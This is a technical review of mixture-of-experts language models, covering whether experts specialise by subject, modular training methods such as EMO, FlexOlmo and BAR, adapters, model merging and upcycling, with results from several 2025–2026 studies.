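Part of their argument is that a dense model needs roughly n parameters to memorise the labels of n random sequences, while a one-layer mixture-of-experts model can do it with roughly √(nm) active parameters, where m is the model width. For a million sequences and a width of 100, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The mixture still has to store about a million parameters in total, but it can use a small part of them to look up each answer.

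The reasoning task is to decide whether two points in a network are connected by a path of exactly two steps. This requires combining information from many tokens, which attention does. The experts process only what attention has already gathered into one token's stream. If that stream is too narrow to carry the necessary information, no number of experts can recover it, whereas a somewhat wider dense model can solve the problem. The proof covers only single-layer models, so it doesn't rule out solutions that use many layers or written-out steps.

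Experiments with 12-layer models gave similar results. Mixture-of-experts models memorised a phone book as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, even with only two of 64 experts active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. Extra experts helped little in finding the shortest path through a network of 50 points, where performance depended mainly on the number of active parameters. In models trained on ordinary text and mathematics, extra experts likewise helped more with factual questions than with reasoning.

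This comparison is demanding for mixture-of-experts models, though, because a dense model with the same total parameters does far more computation per token. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with the same perplexity, the two types were about equally good at reasoning, and the mixture-of-experts models were better at factual questions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the mixture-of-experts model also scored higher than the dense one on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but both scores were very low (5.2 and 2.7).

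Nakamura and colleagues found that extra experts can eventually make reasoning worse. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 were active, on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts, the training loss kept falling and answers to trivia questions kept improving. Accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K rose and then fell, and programming tasks showed a similar pattern. Among models with many active parameters, the less sparse ones were better at maths and programming.

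Further training with reinforcement learning raised the maths scores but did not remove the decline. Neither did taking the most common of 128 answers to each question. Abnar and colleagues had also found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension at the same loss, but that writing out intermediate steps helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones. The two results may not conflict, since voting among many answers differs from reasoning at greater length.

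One likely cause of the decline is a shortage of data. Each expert trains on only some of the tokens, so adding experts leaves fewer tokens for each. The models in the study reasoned best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for the dataset used. Nakamura and colleagues expect that with more data, sparser models could also be best for reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, with 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, is close to the 20-token ratio at about 22 tokens per parameter, despite having far more experts than most of the models in the study.

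## What do the experts in a mixture specialise in?

The designers of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model don't assign subjects such as mathematics or law to the experts, though the word "expert" suggests a division by subject. Any division of labour therefore has to develop during training.

In an early search for experts that specialise by subject, Mixtral's developers saw no obvious pattern in which experts the router chose for texts on different topics. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and runs two on each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites this result as an example of how hard experts have been to interpret. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes Mixtral as an exception, probably because its developers "upcycled" it, which usually means starting the experts as copies of a block from a trained dense model. The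 developers of several other models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the small open model OLMoE, did find that the router chose different experts for texts from different domains.

Five studies from 2026 have taken up the question again, with results that seem to contradict each other.

### Do the same experts handle every subject?

In January, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argued that a small "standing committee" of experts does most of the work whatever the subject. They tested OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, whose routers choose among 64 experts per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, chemistry, and business and law. Then they measured how far the domains shared experts:

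1. Record the share that the router gives each expert at the last token of every question.
2. Average these shares over all the questions in a domain, and list the experts with the highest averages. The list has as many experts as the model runs on one token, which is six or eight.
3. For each pair of domains, divide the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one.

The overlap averaged 0.87 in all three models. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78, so two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average. The committees, which are the experts that ranked consistently high across domains, had one to five members per layer and received up to 70.5% of the router's total weight.

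The overlap was measured at the last token, so it may come from the shared format. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, and at that point the model is about to output a letter.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a clear example of this problem in another model, gpt-oss-20b. Its later layers used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but expert use diverged once the model began to answer the question. The researchers also removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping those the model used most on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but the loss on generated answers rose much more. So experts that look dispensable at the end of a prompt can be important soon afterwards. The effect was absent in ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't reason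 at length before answering, so it may not be equally strong in the three models that Wang, Xu and colleagues tested.

A second test by Wang, Xu and colleagues used ordinary web text, which removes the exam format. It covers only DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and its "domains" are groups of languages, not subjects. Small committees appeared again, with one to four experts that received between 12% and 66% of the router's weight, but most of their members differed from those of the exam committees. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists web-text committees, only eight of the 32 exam-committee members also belong to the web-text committee in the same layer, with at most one per layer. Chance alone would produce about one match across all 14 layers, so some experts seem to be generally useful, but most of the committee depends on the kind of text.

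Committee membership also depends on the number of active experts. When OLMoE ran with six experts per token instead of its usual eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained.

The committees matter for exam questions. Disabling them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer. But the study did not disable other heavily used experts for comparison. The damage also went beyond lost knowledge, because in the worst case only about 5% of the answers the model gave were right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

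### Why similar tokens get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's own April study starts from how the router works. A router multiplies a token's residual stream by fixed weights, so two tokens with nearly the same stream must get nearly the same scores. In the four-expert example from the previous section, changing the stream from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.1) moves each score by at most 0.1, and the router still selects experts 1 and 2. Very different streams can also lead to the same experts, as (10, 20) does in this example.

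The researchers proved a limit on how far apart the scores of two similar tokens can be. In the five models they tested, tokens with similar streams always had similar scores, as expected, but so did some tokens with different streams. The paper's abstract calls similar streams "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use, but these results support only the claim that they are sufficient.

If routing follows the residual stream, an expert can specialise in anything the stream represents, including grammar, style and what the model is about to write. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a passage about code. In later layers, where the stream contains more information about the surrounding text, the experts differed more between the two contexts.

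Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 language models, and fed them to three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of the routing. These lists overlapped by about 60% when two different writers solved the same problem, and by roughly the same amount when one writer solved two different problems. They overlapped much more for repeated attempts by one writer at one problem. Routing therefore depended about as much on which model wrote a solution as on which problem it solved.

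All these texts are mathematics, so the test does not show whether mathematics and law use different experts. In a comparison closer to that question, mathematical and ordinary web pages had less similar streams, and less similar expert use, than pages from the same collection. The study thus explains where specialisation comes from more than it refutes that specialisation exists. A model that represents mathematical and legal text differently can send them to different experts, even if its router has no direct information about the subject.

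### One job per expert, or many?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), also from April, argues that experts do specialise, but in much narrower things than a school subject. One expert in OLMoE's layer 15, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting system for mathematical and scientific documents. Others complete chemical names or the rules of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

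Herbst and colleagues tested 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX symbols and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes that could use between one and 64 neurons from a single expert or, in dense models, a single feed-forward block. One neuron was often nearly enough to identify the concept in the mixture-of-experts models, but did much worse in dense models. Probes on OLMoE-1B-7B beat those on OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with seven times as many active parameters. They conclude that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that polysemanticity decreases as the share of active experts falls.

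The comparison favours the mixtures in two ways. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which excludes many inputs that a neuron could misclassify. They also reported the best result for each concept, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts to search while a dense model has a few dozen blocks. So the experts' neurons may well be cleaner, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

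To find out what whole experts do, Herbst and colleagues collected the 20 texts in which an expert added most to the residual stream. A language model used these texts to write a one-sentence label for the expert. Another model used the label to judge which of 20 further texts strongly activated the expert (half did). Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

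They also wrote new sentences to fit the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For an expert labelled as predicting the end of a common phrase, a sentence might contain "the elephant in the room", and the expert should help the model predict "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. As OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, this mainly means that the router had chosen the expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. In sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert picked at random. The labels therefore predict some of the times when an expert runs, but these results do not show that it is inactive the rest of the time.

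RouterInterp, published in October, suggests that experts specialise in many other things. Lasy and colleagues studied OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b with sparse autoencoders. For each expert, they picked the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. If each expert had a single domain, its features should all fall into one group, while random features would cover about 16.6. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones but still cover many subjects. One expert responded both to instructions in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices. Another responded to medical conditions and electronic components.

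Herbs and C++ are hard to describe as one domain, even if expecting a single group is a little too strict. A genuine medical expert might have features in separate groups for diseases, drugs and anatomy. But the chance figure assumes groups of equal size. It would be lower if they were unequal, and the experts would then be closer to random than they appear.

Lasy and colleagues also retested Herbst and colleagues' method of labelling experts, using 15 texts on which an expert ran and 85 on which it did not. The labels scored only 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test and 0.67 on the original. Descriptions based on up to 45 features per expert scored higher on the same test, at 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE.

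The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference. Herbst and colleagues labelled and tested experts on the texts that activated them most strongly, while Lasy and colleagues tested them on a broader range. An expert can activate most strongly when closing LaTeX brackets and still do many other things. Cammarata's figures for the clean neurons in section four also depend on the minimum activation strength the audit includes.

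Lasy and colleagues suggest that unrelated jobs suit an expert because they rarely come up together and so rarely interfere with each other. The same reasoning is used to explain superposition in neurons.

Smaller experts may be more specialised, but even the smallest don't always have a single specialism. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built a small language model with 1,024 experts per layer, each equivalent to a single neuron. They judged about 15% of the experts to have one clear category, such as European capitals, and 65% to be moderately mixed, based on the words each expert promoted most. Blocking one expert that promoted words about time made such words 34% less likely. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but only about a dozen experts run in each layer, so a random one would rarely have run anyway.

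### Specialised neurons inside mixed experts

In November, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues asked in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) whether neurons, rather than experts, might specialise by subject. They tested six models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They measured how much each neuron added to the residual stream, accounting for the weight the router gave its expert. For each kind of text, they then listed the 6.25% of neurons in each layer that added the most.

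Lists of important neurons from two samples of the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons. Lists from different domains shared 15% to 24%, and random lists would share about 6%. Part of the overlap within a domain arises because the same experts run. But the overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the important neurons within those experts varied at random from sample to sample.

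The two samples from a domain also had the same format and came from the same mix of datasets, which makes high overlap more likely. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with written answers on the same subject, the lists shared only 35% of their neurons on average, against more than 60% for two samples in the same format. A study that uses only multiple-choice questions could therefore easily conclude that some neurons or experts serve every subject when they in fact specialise in the format.

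These specialised neurons were concentrated in a minority of experts. For each domain, between 13% and 23% of the experts contained more than their share of the neurons that appeared on that domain's list alone. Together, these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router also sent them a larger share of its traffic for that domain than for the others, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But the same experts also contained neurons for other domains, so an expert can favour one domain without being dedicated to it.

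Some evidence suggests that the model needs these neurons. Zhou and colleagues removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 11 kinds of text to decide which to keep, and the model's score on a programming test fell to 4%. When they removed the same number but decided which to keep using only the five kinds of text that required written answers, the score was 66.8%.

The division of labour among neurons takes longer to settle than the division among experts. Between neighbouring checkpoints in OLMoE's initial training, the ranking of experts by importance barely changed (a typical correlation of 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar delay in T5, where the experts were groups of neurons they identified after training.

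### Which of these findings conflict?

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate overlap. Wang, Xu and colleagues, and also Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, divide the number of shared experts by the number on at least one list. Zhou and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the length of one list, which gives a higher figure for the same lists. This table puts all the results on the second scale:

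| Study | What the lists contain | What differs between the texts | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | The top six or eight experts at the last token | Subject of exam question | About 93% |
| Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick | The experts that account for 80% of the routing in a solution | Maths problem, or the model that wrote the solution | About 75% |
| Zhou and colleagues | The top 6.25% of neurons over whole texts | Domain | 15–24% |
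| Zhou and colleagues | The top 6.25% of neurons over whole texts | Only the sample | 58–74% |

The low overlap between neurons is compatible with a high overlap between experts, because two domains can use the same expert but rely on different neurons in it.

Two studies disagree about whether the choice of experts depends on the subject. Differences between the models tested don't explain the disagreement, because two models appear in both studies. In one of these, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Wang, Xu and colleagues found almost the same experts in every domain, while Zhou and colleagues found that experts with many neurons for a domain received a share of the traffic 26 percentage points higher in that domain than elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues' result is the better guide to ordinary use, since it covers whole texts in several formats. But a few experts may still dominate at particular moments, such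 as just before an answer to a multiple-choice question.

Herbst and colleagues also disagree with Lasy and colleagues about whether one short description can cover an expert. The broader test supports Lasy and colleagues, at least for the two models they studied. The finding that routing follows the residual stream is compatible with all the other findings, because it concerns what causes an expert's speciality, not how narrow the speciality is.

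An expert in a standard mixture is usually a poor candidate for a functional module. It has clear boundaries and often a recognisable main function, but it tends to do several unrelated things, and the model's handling of each subject depends on neurons in many experts.

### Training experts to work in groups

Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to train experts to be more modular, so that a group of them could handle a subject without the rest. Their model, EMO, released in May 2026, has 128 experts per layer, including one that every token uses. Its training relies only on the boundaries between documents, rather than on domains that people define, as in FlexOlmo (covered in the next section). This assumes that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject.

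During training, the router chooses a pool of experts for each document in every layer:

1. Average the router's shares over all the tokens in the document.
2. Put the experts with the highest averages in the document's pool.
3. Let each token choose its experts only from the pool, and rescale their shares to add up to 1.

For example, a model might have four experts, use one per token, and limit each document to a pool of two. In a document of two tokens, the router's shares for the four experts might be 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 for the first token, and 0.10, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.40 for the second. The averages are 0.35, 0.275, 0.125 and 0.25, so experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would normally use expert 4 but has to use expert 2 instead. Over many documents, experts that serve the same kind of text learn to work together. A document on another subject can have a different pool.

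Load balancing over only a few documents at a time discourages experts from specialising by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite an experiment in which models trained with this kind of balancing used the same experts for every topic. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead balanced expert use across documents on all the machines involved in training. Training was unstable without this change.

They also chose the size of each document's pool at random, from eight experts to all of them. In a shorter trial, a model trained only with pools of 32 scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts, 33.6 with all 128 and 29.6 with eight. A model trained with random pool sizes scored higher at all three sizes, with 37.0, 38.1 and 33.7 respectively.

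In the main comparison, EMO and a standard mixture were trained on the same trillion tokens, each with about 1 billion active and 14 billion total parameters. To select experts for a subject, Wang, Bhagia and Min gave the model a few example questions, ranked the experts in each layer by the average share the router gave them, and kept only the highest-ranked. Keeping 25% of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. It scored only 42.4 on MMLU with all its experts, so a 15-point drop would leave it not far above the 25 expected from guessing.

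Much of the benefit is available without starting again. The researchers took the standard model after its trillion tokens and applied the pool rule during a final 50 billion. These are the MMLU scores:

| Experts kept | Pool rule throughout | Pool rule only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

When all the experts are available, the pool rule slightly lowers scores on four of the five sets of tests. EMO beat the standard model by 0.4 points on MMLU, but it scored 63.1 against 63.9 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, 57.9 against 59.7 on five tests that require written answers, 18.5 against 19.3 on MMLU-Pro, and 12.0 against 13.9 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe this as matching the standard model, which is fair for most of the tests but a little generous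 for GSM8K.

The experts also divide their work differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, the standard model's groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions or definite articles. EMO's groups included health, US politics, and film and music reviews. This is partly a result of the training rule, which makes tokens from the same document share experts. The tests with most of the experts removed are better evidence that groups of experts can do something useful by themselves.

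Groups of experts work best when a task has a clear subject. The averages for MMLU and MMLU-Pro leave out a miscellaneous category called "other". In the shorter trial, groups of 32 and eight experts did worse in this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, but they matched or beat such models on specific subjects. We would expect this if the groups are specialised, but it means that a small group is not a substitute for a small general model.

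The experiments also do not establish a double dissociation. Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the experts for a subject and showed that they were nearly sufficient for it. They did not remove, say, the mathematics experts and check that performance fell in mathematics but not in history. They suggest that developers could disable groups of experts linked to gambling or hazardous biology, which would require this kind of separation.

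## Can modules be trained separately and joined afterwards?

EMO's experts all train together on one collection of text. Developers often want to train parts separately, for example to add a skill to a finished model without repeating its training, or to learn from records that a hospital can't share. Continuing to train a model on new material tends to damage its old skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B further on computer code, and its score on trivia questions fell from 58.5 to 29.9.

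Salatiello borrows from engineering a list of what modular designs allow, including replacing a module, adding one, removing one, and reusing one in a different system. Separate training has made the first three possible in language models, but reuse in a different model remains difficult.

### Small additions to a frozen model

The smallest modules are adapters. Ruder and colleagues describe the first adapters for transformers as narrow layers placed after the attention and feed-forward parts.

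Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead adds a trained change to an existing weight matrix, so that W becomes

W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, with about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 8, A has 8 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 8, for a total of 65,536 parameters, 1/256 as many as W. A reduces the input to eight numbers and B maps those eight back to 4,096, so the change BA can respond to only eight directions of the input. Subtracting BA restores the original model exactly.

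Using several adapters at once is harder. In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) trained one LoRA adapter on biomedical tasks and another on legal tasks, then ran both with equal weight. Llama-3.1-8B's legal score rose from 60.3 to 66.1, but its biomedical score fell from 66.2 to 64.5 despite the biomedical adapter. Its general score fell only from 67.8 to 66.3. Training all the weights instead lowered the general score to 51.6 and the biomedical score to 50.7. Full training lowered Qwen-3-8B's biomedical score much less, from 71.2 to 69.6, so the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the model.

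### Networks that grow instead of changing

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, add a new network for each task. Developers freeze the first network once it has learned task 1, then train a second network for task 2, with connections that let it use the first network's features. No connections run the other way, so learning task 2 can't change the answers to task 1, which depend only on frozen weights.

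However, the system grows with every new task. Ten tasks need ten networks, and if each network takes input from all the earlier ones, there are 45 sets of connections between them. Twenty tasks need 190 sets. Using the system also requires knowing which task an input belongs to, and later learning cannot improve performance on earlier tasks. A separate LoRA adapter for each task gives the same protection with far fewer parameters, provided that only the adapter for the current task is active.

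### Joining whole experts

Branch-Train-MiX uses much larger modules:

1. Make several copies of a trained model.
2. Train each copy separately on one subject.
3. In every layer, place the copies' feed-forward parts side by side as experts. Average the attention weights and the other remaining parameters.
4. Add a router and train the joined model on all the data.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-2 7B on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, then joined them with the original model as a fourth expert. The joined model, called Branch-Train-MiX, averaged 47.9 across several kinds of task, compared with 40.7 for the original and 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data. Branch-Train-Merge, an earlier method that keeps the models whole and averages their predictions, scored 43.4. Four identical experts made from the original model and trained together from the start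 scored 46.3 with the same data and 47.3 with slightly more computation than Branch-Train-MiX, so separate training improved the score only a little. Its main benefit was speed, because the copies didn't have to communicate during training.

Training an expert on code doesn't guarantee that the router will use it for code. The router hardly used the code expert until load balancing was added, when it became the most used expert for both programming and mathematics. In a shorter test, load balancing raised the score on one programming benchmark from 19.5 to 27.4 but lowered the score on school maths problems from 34.6 to 29.8.

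The last step of Branch-Train-MiX requires all the data in one place, which rules it out for owners who can't share theirs. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that requirement:

1. An organiser trains a model on public data and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a model with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on private data.
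3. The owner also trains one row of router weights for the new expert. This row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
4. The organiser collects the experts and their rows, places the experts side by side, and stacks the rows to form a router.

Every new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen copy of the public expert, which makes the new experts more likely to work with each other.

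However, each new expert is trained alongside only the public expert, so training doesn't determine how the new experts should score against each other, such as a news expert against a maths expert on a maths problem. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues therefore lower the scores of all the new experts, so that one ranks above the public expert only if its original score was clearly higher. The organiser can also tune the router on public texts that resemble the private ones.

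Their first comparison used public text, mathematics, educational text and code:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Separately trained models, weights averaged | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, joined using public data only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture with access to all data, same computation | 46.3 |
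| Ordinary mixture with access to all data, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The comparison puts Branch-Train-MiX at a disadvantage, because it normally trains on all the data after joining. The anchor matters, since a version of FlexOlmo without this coordinated training scored only 38.8. With seven private experts, FlexOlmo scored 52.4 on a larger set of tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. This gain of about 24%, and the gain of about 30% in the earlier comparison, are both smaller than the 41% in the paper's abstract. The joined model was worse at programming than the code expert alone (17.2 against 21.0).

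Removing the news expert made FlexOlmo worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Removing the expert also removes the direct influence of the news data, because no other expert was trained on that data. If the organiser has tuned the router, a faint indirect influence could remain, because a classifier trained on the private data selected the public texts used for tuning.

Even if data owners never share their data, a model trained on it can still reveal some of it. The researchers gave the models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and sampled ten continuations of each. They recovered close matches for 1.6% of the documents when using the maths expert's original dense version, 0.7% when using FlexOlmo, and 0.1% when using a public model that had never seen the documents. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend training methods that formally limit what a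 model can reveal about any one example.

### Adding and replacing skills in a finished assistant

FlexOlmo's experts learn from ordinary text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its method, BAR, has to let some of the shared parts change. Tool use, for example, requires new tokens, and the shared parts handle the model's vocabulary. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use with those parts frozen and 46.4 when they could change. BAR lets owners train more of the shared parts at later stages, then averages the resulting versions and trains a router on 5% of the instruction data.

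The joined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 from repeating most of the training with all the data together. These are some of its scores as the researchers added experts one at a time:

| Model | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Maths expert added | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 43.4 |
| Code expert added | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 38.5 |
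| Tool-use expert added | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 40.6 |
| Safety expert added | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |

The table is close to a removal test when read from the bottom up, although the router presumably changed at each step. Removing the safety expert lowers the safety score by 19 points and barely lowers the tool-use score. Removing the tool-use expert lowers the tool-use score by 26 points and the safety score by less than three. This is a double dissociation, which the studies of ordinary mixtures in the previous section did not establish.

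However, an expert can also improve performance outside its specialty. Adding the maths expert raised the safety score by 18 points, probably because its training also included general instructions. A maths expert trained without those instructions scored 43.2 on safety, below the initial model.

Replacing the code expert with one that had newer data and more training raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other score by more than two points.

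The clearest loss was in chat, which fell by ten points. Joining the experts doesn't seem to be the main cause, because chat scores were already between 38 and 43 when each expert was paired only with the anchor. Retraining on everything also lowered the chat score, to 43.2. BAR also saves little computation by leaving experts idle, because its overall score fell from 48.2 with four of the five experts active to 36.8 with three.

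### Merging models into one of the same size

Placing experts side by side makes a model larger each time. Merging keeps it the same size by combining the weights themselves. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), Hitit, Girrbach and Akata give the formula for the simplest method, task arithmetic. With equal emphasis on each model, it is

W = W₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

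W₀ stands for the weights of the shared base model, each Δ is the change that one round of fine-tuning made to them, and λ scales the combined change. If λ is 1/n, the result is the average of the fine-tuned models.

Changes that work alone can interfere when combined, even if they affect different weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in succession, both equal to 1, and two tasks each require it to double the input. Training one copy on the first task raises its first weight to 2, and training another copy on the second task raises its second weight to 2. Each copy now doubles its input correctly. Adding both changes to the original model multiplies the input by 2 × 2 = 4, which is twice the right answer. Averaging the two copies' weights gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which is closer.

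Changes to the same weight can also cancel out, as when one task raises it by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5. A method called TIES is designed to limit such conflicts by discarding small changes, choosing an overall direction (up or down) for each weight, and ignoring changes in the other direction. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) measured the problem by keeping one image-recognition expert fixed and gradually adding the changes from others. The expert became substantially worse at its own task.

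How many models can developers merge? The most extensive evidence comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They made 10,866 merged models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from experts in nine areas of mathematics, science and code. The average loss with k experts followed the formula

L = L∞ + A/(k + b)

Here L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as k grows, and A and b are fitted constants. For example, if L∞ were 0.40, A were 0.20 and b were 1, the loss would be 0.50 with one expert, 0.433 with five and 0.42 with nine. In the actual experiments, five experts typically gave 85% of the improvement that nine gave, and six gave 90%. Benchmark scores levelled off sooner, at around three experts in one set of tests.

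Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, found a similar limit when merging two to ten LoRA adapters. With one method, accuracy on a set of common-sense questions rose from 64.5% with two adapters to 71.1% with six, then fell to 69.9% with ten. Many of the differences beyond four adapters were within the variation between runs, and a few scores kept rising, so the evidence is stronger for a plateau than for a decline.

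*DivMerge* (2025) reports that performance generally falls as the number of merged tasks rises from two to seven, whichever method is used. This need not contradict Wang, Gu and colleagues, who always tested on the same nine areas, so each new expert could add an ability the merged model lacked. If the test covers only the merged tasks, the same weights must handle another tested task with each merge. Skorobogat, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace-Boosted Model Merging*, link the diminishing returns to "rank collapse", in which the combined weight change becomes concentrated in a few directions. Counteracting this improved merges of up to 20 vision models by more than 10%.

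Training specialist models to be more accurate doesn't always make the merged model more accurate. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), image models trained for 2,048 steps were more accurate individually than those trained for 256 steps (90.0% against 88.4%), but with three common merging methods, the less trained models gave about 3% higher accuracy when merged. According to *Model Merging* (2026), models merge more easily when they stay close to their shared base. In an extreme case reported by Morrison and colleagues, the merged model scored 36.9 when the specialists had only fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but 6.5 when some had first been trained on large collections of specialist text.

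Most of these studies trained their specialists for the experiment. Hitit and colleagues instead took four language models and, for each, used 12 publicly available versions with overlapping or conflicting purposes. Of the six merging methods they tried, only task arithmetic reliably beat the base model, usually by less than one percentage point.

### Turning one model into several experts

The experts in an upcycled mixture start as identical copies of a dense model's feed-forward part, so at first the router's choice makes no difference. If the router gives two copies weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the output still matches the original's exactly. The copies begin to diverge when the router sends them different tokens. In *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), models with randomly initialised experts took a long time to catch up with models that started from copies.

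The copies diverge to varying degrees. In upcycled models that process both images and text, *Dirichlet-Prior Shaping* (2025) found that the router still gave every expert nearly the same share, a sign that the experts had barely specialised. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* that training the dense model for longer gives the mixture a better start but slows its later improvement. They suggest that the copies begin so close to a good solution that they change little relative to one another. With enough further training, building a mixture from scratch becomes more efficient than upcycling.

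Developers can make the copies differ by adding noise or by randomising part of each one, as *Marco-MoE* (2026) does. But randomising weights destroys some of what the model had learned. In translation tests with limited training data, *SPRI* (2026) found that earlier upcycling methods all did worse than fine-tuning the dense model. *DivMoE* (2026) reports that splitting copies of one model into many small experts can reduce accuracy almost to chance. Its solution includes starting from models already trained on different subjects, much as Branch-Train-MiX does.

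Cao and colleagues gave each copy a subject from the start. They first trained the router to tell general, biomedical and legal text apart, using 256 examples of each. Then they trained one copy per subject, keeping everything else frozen except the router. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.4 on biomedical tasks and 69.0 on legal ones, while four upcycling methods that updated all the weights scored between 49 and 57. The gap was much smaller for Qwen-3-8B, which scored 72.2 on legal tasks, compared with 71.2 for the best alternative. The router chose the right subject 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 43% to 70% without the special training.

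### Why modules rarely move between model families

An undertrained router is the easiest obstacle to remove when joining modules. BAR's router needed only a small sample of the instruction data, and Cao and colleagues' router needed a few hundred examples before the main training.

A shared starting point matters more, especially for merging. Suppose two networks each have one neuron for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, but in the opposite order. Both networks work, but averaging them position by position gives two neurons that each respond half to vertical edges and half to horizontal ones. Copies of one trained model usually avoid this because their neurons start in the same order. Hitit and colleagues note that models from different bases need their neurons matched before merging, and that several methods attempt this. Models from different families also often differ in number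 of layers or matrix size, so some weights have no counterpart to merge with.

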